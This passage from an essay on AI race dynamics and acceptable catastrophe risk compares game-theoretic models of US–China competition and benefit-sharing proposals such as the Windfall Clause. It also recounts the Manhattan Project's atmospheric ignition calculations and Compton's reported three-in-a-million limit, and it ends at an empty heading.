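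C can be estimated from Jones's units. If losing means halved consumption and 2% growth, an average American's loss from extinction is 7.2 times the difference between winning and losing, which puts an evenly matched race in the Trust range. If losing means only a ten-year delay, C is about 61, and the country should pause even if its rival races. For a rival whose people consume 40% as much as Americans, the same utility function gives a C of only 2.2 when losing means domination. If that rival were the laggard in the table, it would race while the richer leader paused.

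Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Tan because, in their model, a country that pauses can still win, and its caution lowers the risk of catastrophe. When it is evenly matched with a rival that races, it has an 18% chance of winning, and the overall risk falls from 15% to about 12%. In Tan's model, a country that waits can't win, and the risk is the same whoever deploys. If a pausing country had no chance of winning in Roussel and colleagues' model, the severity of a catastrophe would also stop affecting its decision against a racing rival.

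The other reason is that the models make different assumptions about the rival. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Roussel and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues let both sides choose. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable among countries that choose before a race begins, but says his own result describes a race already under way. The disagreement is then about whether two governments that have started to race can still change each other's plans.

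Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suggest that rivals can sometimes avoid racing. They model two firms, though they think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of what researchers know how to make safe. The firms race when the danger is low and settle into keeping pace with safety research when it is high. When the danger is moderate, either pattern can last, depending on what the firms expect each other to do.

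Both firms gain from jointly keeping pace with safety research when the effective yearly chance of disaster from racing exceeds the profit growth they give up by slowing down. If profits grow by 10% a year with racing and 5% with pacing, that threshold is 5%. In a disaster, these firms lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted any of the loss to society would find restraint easier, and the same should hold for governments that count their citizens' deaths.

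### The most reckless player

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a race in which each competitor chooses how far to relax its safety limits. Looser limits make a competitor's technology stronger, but the riskiest choice sets the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. Any stricter competitor gives up strength without reducing the danger, so it relaxes its limits to match. All competitors end up with the same limits, which are determined by the one that values winning most.

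In one of Polborn's examples, two countries each value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and strength has a moderate influence on who wins. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7%. If one country comes to value victory at half of the loss, the chance rises to 23%, and the other country accepts that risk too, although its own values haven't changed. If both still value victory at a tenth of the loss but strength is nearly decisive, the chance is 42%. Yet with those values, neither country would accept more than about a 9% chance of catastrophe, even to turn certain defeat into certain victory.

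These are the best outcomes the competitors can sustain. It is also always stable for every country to be totally reckless, because no country gains by being careful alone. In the same example, a single developer would take no risk, because it would win whatever it did.

In this model, adding competitors beyond two lowers the risk of catastrophe, as long as no competitor values winning more than it fears catastrophe. With five competitors instead of two, the 6.7% chance falls to 4.5%, because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide the contest.

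Polborn's later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), suggests the opposite. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region.

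Governments face the same choice between speed and safety with limited chips and engineers, so that part should apply to countries too. The remedies apply less well, because a regulator has to impose them and no regulator has authority over both countries. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers and limits on resources can help in some circumstances. The developer nation could merge or restrain its own companies, which would reduce the number of racers but not remove the foreign one.

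### What the United States and China have said and done

Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also cite Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity.

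Much of this evidence is old, and some of it no longer stands. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI action plan that July stressed American leadership. The polls cover only Americans, and a stable pause also depends on what China's leaders think. According to the August 2026 post, Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but outsiders can't easily tell what this means. Chinese investment suggests less hesitation. Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

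American company leaders have gone further than their government in supporting a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but neither appeal binds Chinese companies. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

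The US and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By the standards of these models, that was easy to agree on, because neither country gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. A limit on how capable their AI may become would be much harder to agree on, and neither government has publicly accepted one.

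Talks alone don't show which game the two countries are in, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for restraint, hoping its rival would slow down. Accepting inspections would be better evidence, since a country that wanted to cheat would lose by being watched. Abraham and colleagues think cooperation needs shared information and a way to check each side's commitments. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for longer. Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so a government that watched only public releases could miss how far ahead its rival was.

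Racing can also create dangers unrelated to unsafe AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who would grow fastest by cooperating, though each does best by sabotaging the other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. If sabotage led to war, a country that raced to avoid coming second could lose many of its people before anyone had built AGI.

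## Whether sharing the benefits can close the gap

Sharing the benefits of AI could raise what people elsewhere gain, lower what the developer nation keeps, and make coming second in a race less harmful. Raising other people's gains changes only how much risk a global planner would accept. The developer nation becomes more cautious only if it keeps less or has less to fear from losing the race.

### What a transfer does to each cutoff

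In the two-country example with a 40-year diffusion lag, the planner would accept a 2.9% risk and the developer nation 4.9%. Suppose that, if AI succeeds, the developer nation gives away a tenth of its consumption every year, split equally among everyone elsewhere. At first this adds about 1% to consumption elsewhere, because there are 24 recipients for each giver. The developer nation's economy grows much faster than the others, so after 40 years the transfer adds about 25%. With the transfer, each person elsewhere gains 11.6 units of welfare from AI instead of 8.4, and the planner would accept a 3.9% risk.

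Sharing a tenth of its consumption lowers the developer nation's own cutoff only from 4.9% to 4.6%. With gamma at 2, that loss matters little to people whom AI has made many times richer. Each citizen gives up 0.9 units out of a gain of 16.7, while the 24 people elsewhere for each citizen gain 77 units between them. Because the nation loses so little, sharing hardly changes how much risk it will accept. It would have to give up about 45% of its consumption before its own cutoff fell to 2.9%.

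A transfer of about 16% would make the two cutoffs equal, at 4.4%. By comparison, the United States spent a little over 0.2% of its national income on foreign aid in 2024, before it cut the program sharply. The result also depends on the shared utility function. If people value their lives in proportion to their incomes, the 10% transfer raises the cutoff elsewhere from 1.0% to only 1.4%.

The developer nation could instead share technology and know-how, which would shorten the lag. Cutting the lag from 40 years to 26 raises the planner's cutoff from 2.9% to 4.9%, the same as the developer nation's. The developer nation could give up very little by doing this.

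In a race, sharing can have a much larger effect on the developer nation. If its rival will build AI at a 10% risk, the developer nation would accept a 21% risk to avoid being dominated, but only 11.4% if losing meant waiting ten years for faster growth. A promise from the rival to share its gains and leave others alone could nearly halve the risk the developer nation would accept. The developer nation's own promise would have the same kind of effect on the rival. Each side has to believe the other's promise, and a one-sided promise would lower only the risk that its recipient would accept.

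### Sharing as a safety measure

At a 4% risk and a 40-year lag, the developer nation goes ahead and the planner objects. If a sharing program cuts the lag to 26 years, each person elsewhere expects to gain 2.6 units of welfare instead of losing 3.4, so the planner approves and the gap between the cutoffs closes. But the program doesn't change what the developer nation builds or when, so the risk is still 4%, or about 330 million expected deaths.

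The program closes the gap by making the gamble better for more people, which raises the planner's cutoff to the developer nation's level. It could therefore increase the risk that humanity runs, which is a serious objection to sharing as a safety measure. A government that cared about everyone in the world would hold back at a 4% risk if the lag were 40 years and go ahead if it were 26. Going ahead would be right by the planner's standard, but someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would see that as a drawback of the program.

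Sharing can also fail to close the gap when a catastrophe would kill a larger share of people abroad than at home. If it would kill 10% of people in the developer nation and 30% elsewhere, and the lag is 20 years, the developer nation would accept a risk of up to 49% and the planner up to 21%. Ending the lag would raise the planner's cutoff only to 42%.

Defenders of sharing can reply that people who bear a risk are owed a share of the proceeds. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits, partly because all of humanity will have borne the risk before a few firms collect the money. A farmer in Malawi would die in an extinction just as a programmer in California would, but might get none of the gains if AI succeeded. On this view, the country developing AI owes the farmer a share even if paying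 it does nothing to reduce the danger.

The reply is persuasive about fairness but doesn't answer the objection. The farmer gets paid only if AI succeeds, since nobody can be paid after an extinction. He also hasn't agreed to the gamble, and a larger payment isn't consent. His government might accept the money on his behalf, and the developer nation could then claim an approval he never gave. Fairness is a good reason to share the benefits, but a government that shares them still needs separate measures to lower the risk.

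### How much the winner of a race would have to give up

In Tan's race model, two countries deploy too early because the shared cost of a catastrophe cancels out of each one's decision. Tan also calculates how much of the prize the winner would have to give the loser to prevent this. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, I the cost of building it, D each country's loss in a catastrophe, and S the share of the prize that goes to the follower. Countries race once the prize is larger than

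I ÷ (π × (1 − 2S))

The share counts twice because every dollar that passes to the follower makes leading worse and following better. A planner who counts both countries would deploy only when the prize is larger than

(I + 2(1 − π)D) ÷ π

The share doesn't appear here, because moving money between the countries leaves their total unchanged. Setting the two thresholds equal and solving for S gives

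S* = (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The winner must therefore give up a share of the benefits equal to one country's expected loss from catastrophe divided by the planner's full cost of deploying. The full cost is the building cost plus both countries' expected losses. At that share, a country deploys only when both countries expect to at least break even.

In the earlier example, building costs 10 and a catastrophe, which has a 10% chance, costs each country 500. Each country's expected loss is 50 and the planner's full cost is 110, so the follower must get about 45% of the prize. If the catastrophe costs each country 1,000, the share rises to 48%. It never exceeds half, but it approaches half whenever the expected loss is large compared with the cost of building.

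Smaller shares do little to close the gap. With a loss of 500, countries with no sharing agreement race once the prize passes 11, while the planner would wait until it reached 122. Giving the follower a 10% share raises the countries' threshold to 14, a 20% share raises it to 19, and a 40% share raises it only to 56.

The formula assumes two identical countries that care only about expected payoffs, have the same chance of building a safe system and would lose the same amount in a catastrophe. It leaves out losses in the rest of the world, and counting those would push the required share even closer to half. It also assumes the prize can be divided. That is true of profits but not of military dominance, which Tan describes as a large part of what the winner gets.

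To slow the race in Tan's model, the money has to go to the rival. Payments to Malawi would raise the planner's cutoff in the two-country example, but they wouldn't slow the race, because Malawi isn't in it.

If the follower got exactly half the benefits, neither country would want to build first, because both would get the same share but only the builder would pay. Tan thinks it is sensible to share somewhat too much, because a delay only postpones the gains from AI, whereas ruin is permanent. But people who died of ordinary causes during the delay would never receive those gains.

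Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more hopeful about competing companies in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model, each firm chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the fastest firm wins. The more firms fear losing, the less safety the winner can maintain while staying ahead. If full safety would slow the leading firm by five times its lead, and each firm sees a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster, the winner has only a 25% chance of avoiding disaster.

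Suppose all the firms promise to give half of the prize to good causes, and value each dollar given to those causes at 60 cents. By the same formulas, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 40%. If they promise about 83%, it reaches 100%. With that larger pledge, the winner's expected payoff rises from 25% to 67% of what a safe win would be worth with no pledge, and the loser's rises from 5% to 53%. This is why Bova and colleagues expect firms to join, and to be most eager when competition is most dangerous.

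The pledge improves safety only because the firms care about the causes, and even a large pledge would have no effect if they didn't value them at all. Bova and colleagues also propose that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects the first to sign, but if American firms signed and one Chinese competitor refused, no firm would owe anything.

### The designs on offer

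The main proposals differ in how much they would share and in whether anyone could force the developer to pay.

| Design | Size | Who would receive it | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | 1% to 50% of profits in successive brackets | Causes that a separate distributor chooses | Yearly profit above 0.1% of world output | Contract, in a national court |
| Open global investment | Whatever investors buy | Shareholders | Purchase of shares | Property law, possibly treaties |
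| Access to models and computing power | Set by the provider | Users and governments the provider accepts | Provider's decision | Weak, since the provider or its government can end access |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (2024) | $100 million pledged | Developing countries | Government funding | None from outside |
| AI companies' mission statements | Unspecified | Everyone | None | None in practice |

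Under the Windfall Clause, a firm would pay a share of its profits that rises in brackets, like an income tax. The brackets are set as percentages of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The firm would owe 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion that year. At today's output, a firm would start paying at around $130 billion in yearly profit, which only a handful of companies have ever reached. The 20% rate would start at $1.3 trillion, which no company has approached.

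The $488 billion would be less than a tenth of the firm's profit and 0.18% of world output. If it raised consumption outside the developer nation by 0.18%, the planner's cutoff would rise by about 0.03 percentage points in the example with a 40-year lag. A firm that earned 20% of world output would owe 6.8% of world output. If that raised consumption elsewhere by 6.8% from the first day, the planner's cutoff would rise from 2.9% to 4.0%. The clause therefore matters for the global calculation only if one firm earns a very large share of world output.

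O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law probably lets directors make such a promise, because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company promised it. For a firm with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion, they estimate the present cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million, or about $414 million in 2010 dollars. They compare the clause to the stock options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time but later made him billions. The argument gets weaker as AI improves and a firm's chance of earning the money rises. At a 20% chance, the same calculation gives a cost of $13 billion, so the promise would be hardest for a board to justify when it was most likely to matter.

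O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits might be better overall. The clause's advantage is that its money could go abroad, whereas governments usually spend tax revenue at home. A longer report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presents the clause as one of many possible solutions and leaves its exact terms open.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks argues that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers, giving them another reason to hurry. A chief executive who expected to direct hundreds of billions of dollars in donations would gain a great deal of influence by winning the race. Commenters on the post replied that an independent trust could hold the money, or that each shareholder could decide where their part went. A trust seems better, since shareholders who already give to charity might give less of their own money.

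In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Each country might be limited to, say, 20% of a company. Bostrom describes the model as basically the status quo and doesn't claim to be highly confident in it. He compares it with a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), he puts worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and the government project at 0.96.

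Both numbers are very unequal. Investment is also a weak form of benefit-sharing, because investors pay for what they get. A Norwegian pension fund that buys shares at the market price gains if AI does better than the price implies, but nobody has given it anything. People who can't afford shares get nothing directly, though Bostrom suggests that charities or governments could buy shares for them, and he expects taxes on dividends to spread some of the gains. The plan does more to ease the race, because foreign governments and wealthy investors would own part of the winner. Still, Bostrom expects rivals such as China to keep their own projects, since the United States could refuse to sell them the best systems.

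*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides what a country could share into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Sharing access may add little where markets already provide it, and by January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Funding electricity, internet connections and locally useful software would probably shorten the lag more, and Dennis and colleagues consider digital infrastructure a low-risk place to start.

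Sharing chips or technical knowledge with a competitor is riskier. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which such sharing narrows the gap between leader and laggard and brings the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money doesn't have this effect unless the recipient spends it on chips. A safe program would therefore give bystander countries both technology and money, but give rivals mostly money.

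Actual commitments are much smaller than any of these designs. The $100 million that the United States pledged in 2024 is about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China names shared benefits as a basic principle and promises to help poorer countries with infrastructure. India made wider access to AI a main theme of the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, but declarations from such summits are voluntary, so no government has to pay.

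UN member governments have agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest could host negotiations on sharing AI's benefits. Bostrom describes the UN advisory body's 2024 proposals, which include a scientific panel and training programs, as relatively modest. The first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits", and Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither statement includes an amount, a recipient or a date. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

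### What happened with nuclear technology

The closest historical test is Atoms for Peace. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share peaceful nuclear technology with the rest of the world. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote that technology and check that recipients didn't use it for weapons. Eisenhower had wanted the great powers to contribute nuclear material to a bank run by the agency, but the bank never held much. Instead, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries, mostly through direct deals. In 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the exchange explicit by entitling countries that gave up nuclear weapons to peaceful technology.

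Dennis and colleagues mention a proposal for a similar bargain on AI, in which the United States would lead an alliance of countries committed to safe development and to keeping the most dangerous models from outsiders. They say such bargains have worked in other fields. Only a few countries have built nuclear weapons, which fits that view, but American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons program also held countries back, so nobody can say how much sharing the benefits contributed.

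The benefits also spread less widely than Eisenhower promised. Most nuclear power plants are in rich countries and China, and Africa's only working plant is in South Africa. Research reactors were easier to give away than the grids, engineers and money that a country needs to use nuclear power. AI models may likewise be easier to share than what a country needs to use them.

India's case showed both main dangers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for decades to a power plant at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but in 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, American shipments stopped, and France took over the supply.

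Americans could see this as a reasonable response to the test, while Indians could see it as a broken contract. An AI agreement that made access conditional on safety would lead to the same quarrel, because the country supplying the models would also judge whether the others had met the conditions.

A supplier of reactor fuel keeps some control after the first delivery, because the fuel runs out. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers keeps similar control, because it can cut off a customer who misuses the model. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't take them back. Poorer countries would then have permanent access to the model's benefits, but criminals could also keep using it.

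### Whether the leader would keep its promise

A promise to share is easy to make before anyone knows who will win. By the time the winner decides whether to keep that promise, it may be far richer and stronger than everyone it promised to pay. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to withdraw from a pledge once they learn who is ahead in a race, but their finding covers only the period before someone wins. They acknowledge that a firm with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

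A firm wouldn't need that much power to refuse to pay. If it owes $488 billion a year and thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would make it pay, refusing saves it about $195 billion a year on average, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. It could also sell its technology to a company that never signed. Courts in many countries are reluctant to enforce a promise made for nothing in return, and a court would struggle to value future profits. The clause would be stronger if the firm received something in exchange and if a named recipient had enough at stake to sue.

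Companies can change their structure before any windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and promised everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26%. That stake is worth a great deal in ordinary circumstances, but if profits had become astronomical, the original arrangement would have given the nonprofit nearly all of them.

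The developer nation's government could also tax away a firm's donations, seize the firm or forbid it to serve foreigners. In June 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models with a single order.

Ordinary citizens would have little to gain from breaking a modest promise to share. With gamma at 2, giving up a tenth of consumption lowers a person's wellbeing by 0.11 points a year at today's American income, but by only 0.011 once that person is ten times richer. The promise therefore gets easier to keep as the country gets richer. Tan's 45% share would be much harder to honor. In Jones's model, giving up 45% of consumption would take away about 40% of citizens' total gain from AI. Leaders who want power more than consumption would be tempted to break even a modest promise, especially if the money went to a rival's army.

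The leader can make its promise more believable by giving up control of something before it wins. Tan's proposal for private liability uses this idea by having a developer hand money to an independent custodian before deployment and lose it if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as the planner, the deposit would have to equal both countries' losses from ruin, a sum Tan admits nobody could raise for a global catastrophe. A deposit backing a sharing promise could be much smaller because it would have to cover only the payments.

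Bostrom suggests several protections for foreign investors against the American government. A company could keep data centers and copies of its models abroad, and governments could write investors' rights into treaties. He also describes a remote switch for data centers in the United States. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the machines would run only while at least four of them sent signals, so shutting them down would take six countries. The switch would work only while the leader depended on those data centers. A government planning to break its word could build others without the switch, and the countries with keys could threaten a shutdown to demand concessions unrelated to sharing the benefits.

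Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient can end up worse off than if it had never been promised anything. A country that gave up its own AI program for a share of the benefits would have nothing to fall back on if the payments stopped. Its ability to restart the program would be the best guarantee that the leader kept paying, but a rival that could restart quickly would also still be competing with the leader.

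Shares and infrastructure avoid some of this, because the recipient gets them before anyone has won. A power line in Malawi stays there even if the developer nation changes its mind. A company that gave shares to a trust in 2026 would have to seize them to take them back, which is harder to do quietly than missing a payment. But these early transfers have to come from companies that are still spending heavily to build AI, before anyone knows which of them will earn a windfall.

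## The atmospheric ignition calculations, 1942 to 1946

No government has published a risk cutoff for AI, but the United States has already had to judge a risk to everyone on Earth. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build an atomic bomb, asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it could, their first test might kill everyone, including people in countries that knew nothing about the project.

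### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley, California. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use the heat of a fission bomb, which splits heavy atomic nuclei, to fuse light nuclei and release even more energy. He then realized that the nitrogen in the air might fuse too, and that the reaction might spread. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) note in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the group also considered reactions between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor.

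Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and thought a chain reaction very unlikely. He said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the plutonium work in Chicago, who was on vacation. Wiescher and Langanke date the trip to 1942, which fits the Berkeley meeting better than Nautilus' date of July 1943. Oppenheimer and Compton decided to continue with the bomb while the project's scientists worked out how large the danger was.

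Participants later disagreed about how long the worry lasted. Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer wanted more experiments. Robert Serber, another physicist at Berkeley, remembered that Bethe had settled the question within hours. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. James Conant, a senior science official who watched the test, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. People around him had been joking about that possibility a few minutes earlier.

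### The calculation in LA-602

Nitrogen nuclei repel one another, but at extreme temperatures they can collide hard enough to fuse. The reaction that worried the physicists most turns two of them into magnesium and helium. These fast-moving fragments heat the surrounding air, which could make more nitrogen fuse. But loose electrons in the hot air pick up some of the energy and give it off as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

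In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its number, LA-602. They compared the two rates with a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Because they lacked measurements, the three men deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they assumed a reaction probability about sixteen times the highest that physicists had measured when firing neutrons at nitrogen.

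Even with these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, meaning that the air would lose at least about 1.6 units of energy for every unit that fusion supplied. It reached that minimum at just over 10 million electron volts, or more than 100 billion degrees Celsius. According to Wiescher and Langanke, bombs heat air to a few million degrees.

A bomb would also have to heat enough air, because in a small fireball the fast fragments would escape before giving up their energy. Konopinski and his colleagues estimated that the reaction needed a ball of air 57 meters in radius. Heating that much air to 10 million electron volts would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a much larger fireball, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy, stopping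 the reaction.

The report ends less confidently. Konopinski and his colleagues found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they allowed a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

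Later work supported the calculations. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure fusion between nitrogen nuclei, and its scientists found that fusion was less probable than LA-602 had assumed. One of them, Alexander Zucker, said later that security rules had kept him from learning why anyone wanted the data. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

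LA-602 came out 13 months after Trinity, though some popular accounts, such as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), date it to about six months before the test. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, one of them underwater. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, but it isn't clear how closely the reasoning before Trinity matched LA-602. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

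### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If her report is accurate, Compton is one of the few people to have set a numerical limit on a risk to all of humanity.

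It is doubtful that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk of ignition. In 1976 Bethe called the claim nonsense and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus also questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of his quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

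LA-602 contains no probability, which is another reason for doubt. A safety factor of 1.6 means that energy losses exceed gains by 60% under pessimistic assumptions. Turning that into a chance of disaster would require estimating how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and no known wartime document contains such an estimate.

Retellings have also changed the number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, while a Guardian article from the same year, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*, gives one in three million. The larger figure is 90 times the smaller.

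Taken at face value, Compton's reported limit of three in a million was strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size meant about 6,900 expected deaths, about 420 of them American. The war had been killing an average of about 300 Americans a day. If a government counted only its own citizens' lives and expected the bomb to save 100,000 of them, it could have accepted a risk of about one in 1,400, more than 200 times Compton's limit. A lower limit makes sense for anyone who thinks that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, or who doesn't fully trust the calculation.

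### A national decision about a global risk

American officials and scientists working for the American government, including recent refugees from Europe such as Bethe and Teller, judged the risk. Secrecy kept the question from the public and from almost every other government. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there was no evidence the scientists had raised it with civilian authorities. That may be too strong, since Conant was a civilian official, and Serber recalled that the question got into a document sent to Washington and kept coming back. But there is no known record of Roosevelt or Truman weighing the risk.

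Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised the question again in March 1946, before the underwater test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He worried most that the public might turn against science if it learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, but nobody has shown that it changed the tests.

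Compton reasoned like a global planner in putting human survival ahead of an American victory. He told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the expected gains from the bomb were those of a country at war, which at first wanted to have it before Germany did and by 1945 wanted to end the war with Japan. A global planner would also have counted the people the bomb was meant to kill. The attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 150,000 people, and historians still disagree about how much the bombings shortened the war.

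Fear of a German bomb made it harder to stop the American project. If Germany was going to explode a bomb anyway, American restraint would not have protected the atmosphere, since the risk of ignition was the same whichever country exploded it. This is the usual argument for continuing when a rival is racing, but it could not justify the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier and American investigators had found evidence in late 1944 that its bomb project was far behind.

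The German government faced the same question with less information. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no clear answer. According to Speer's memoir, Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a burning planet but sometimes joked that scientists might set the globe on fire. Nautilus attributes the German project's weakness to doubts that a bomb would be ready in time to affect the war.

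### Castle Bravo

The United States made a serious mistake in a related calculation for Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb it tested at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. *Experiment in Annihilation*, citing press reports of the time, gives an expected yield of four to six megatons and an actual yield of about fourteen. Later accounts usually put the actual yield at fifteen.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as nearly inert. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing extra tritium and a much larger explosion than they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September. Most of the people exposed were foreigners who had no say in the test.

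Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the scientists got one of the two calculations right and the other wrong. He thinks this level of reliability was too low to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 50%.

The comparison is fair, except that Bravo's designers used their best estimates to predict a yield, while Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated every danger they could think of to show that the atmosphere couldn't ignite. Their exaggeration protected them against wrong numbers for the reactions they considered, but not against a reaction they had left out, which is close to what went wrong in 1954.

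LA-602 left out one reaction. Wiescher and Langanke note that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. This couldn't ignite the atmosphere, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in it.

A small chance of this kind of error can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the wartime physicists had missed something important, and a one-in-100 chance that the omission made ignition possible. The risk from that error alone would have been one in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck reported.

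### A Compton constant for AI

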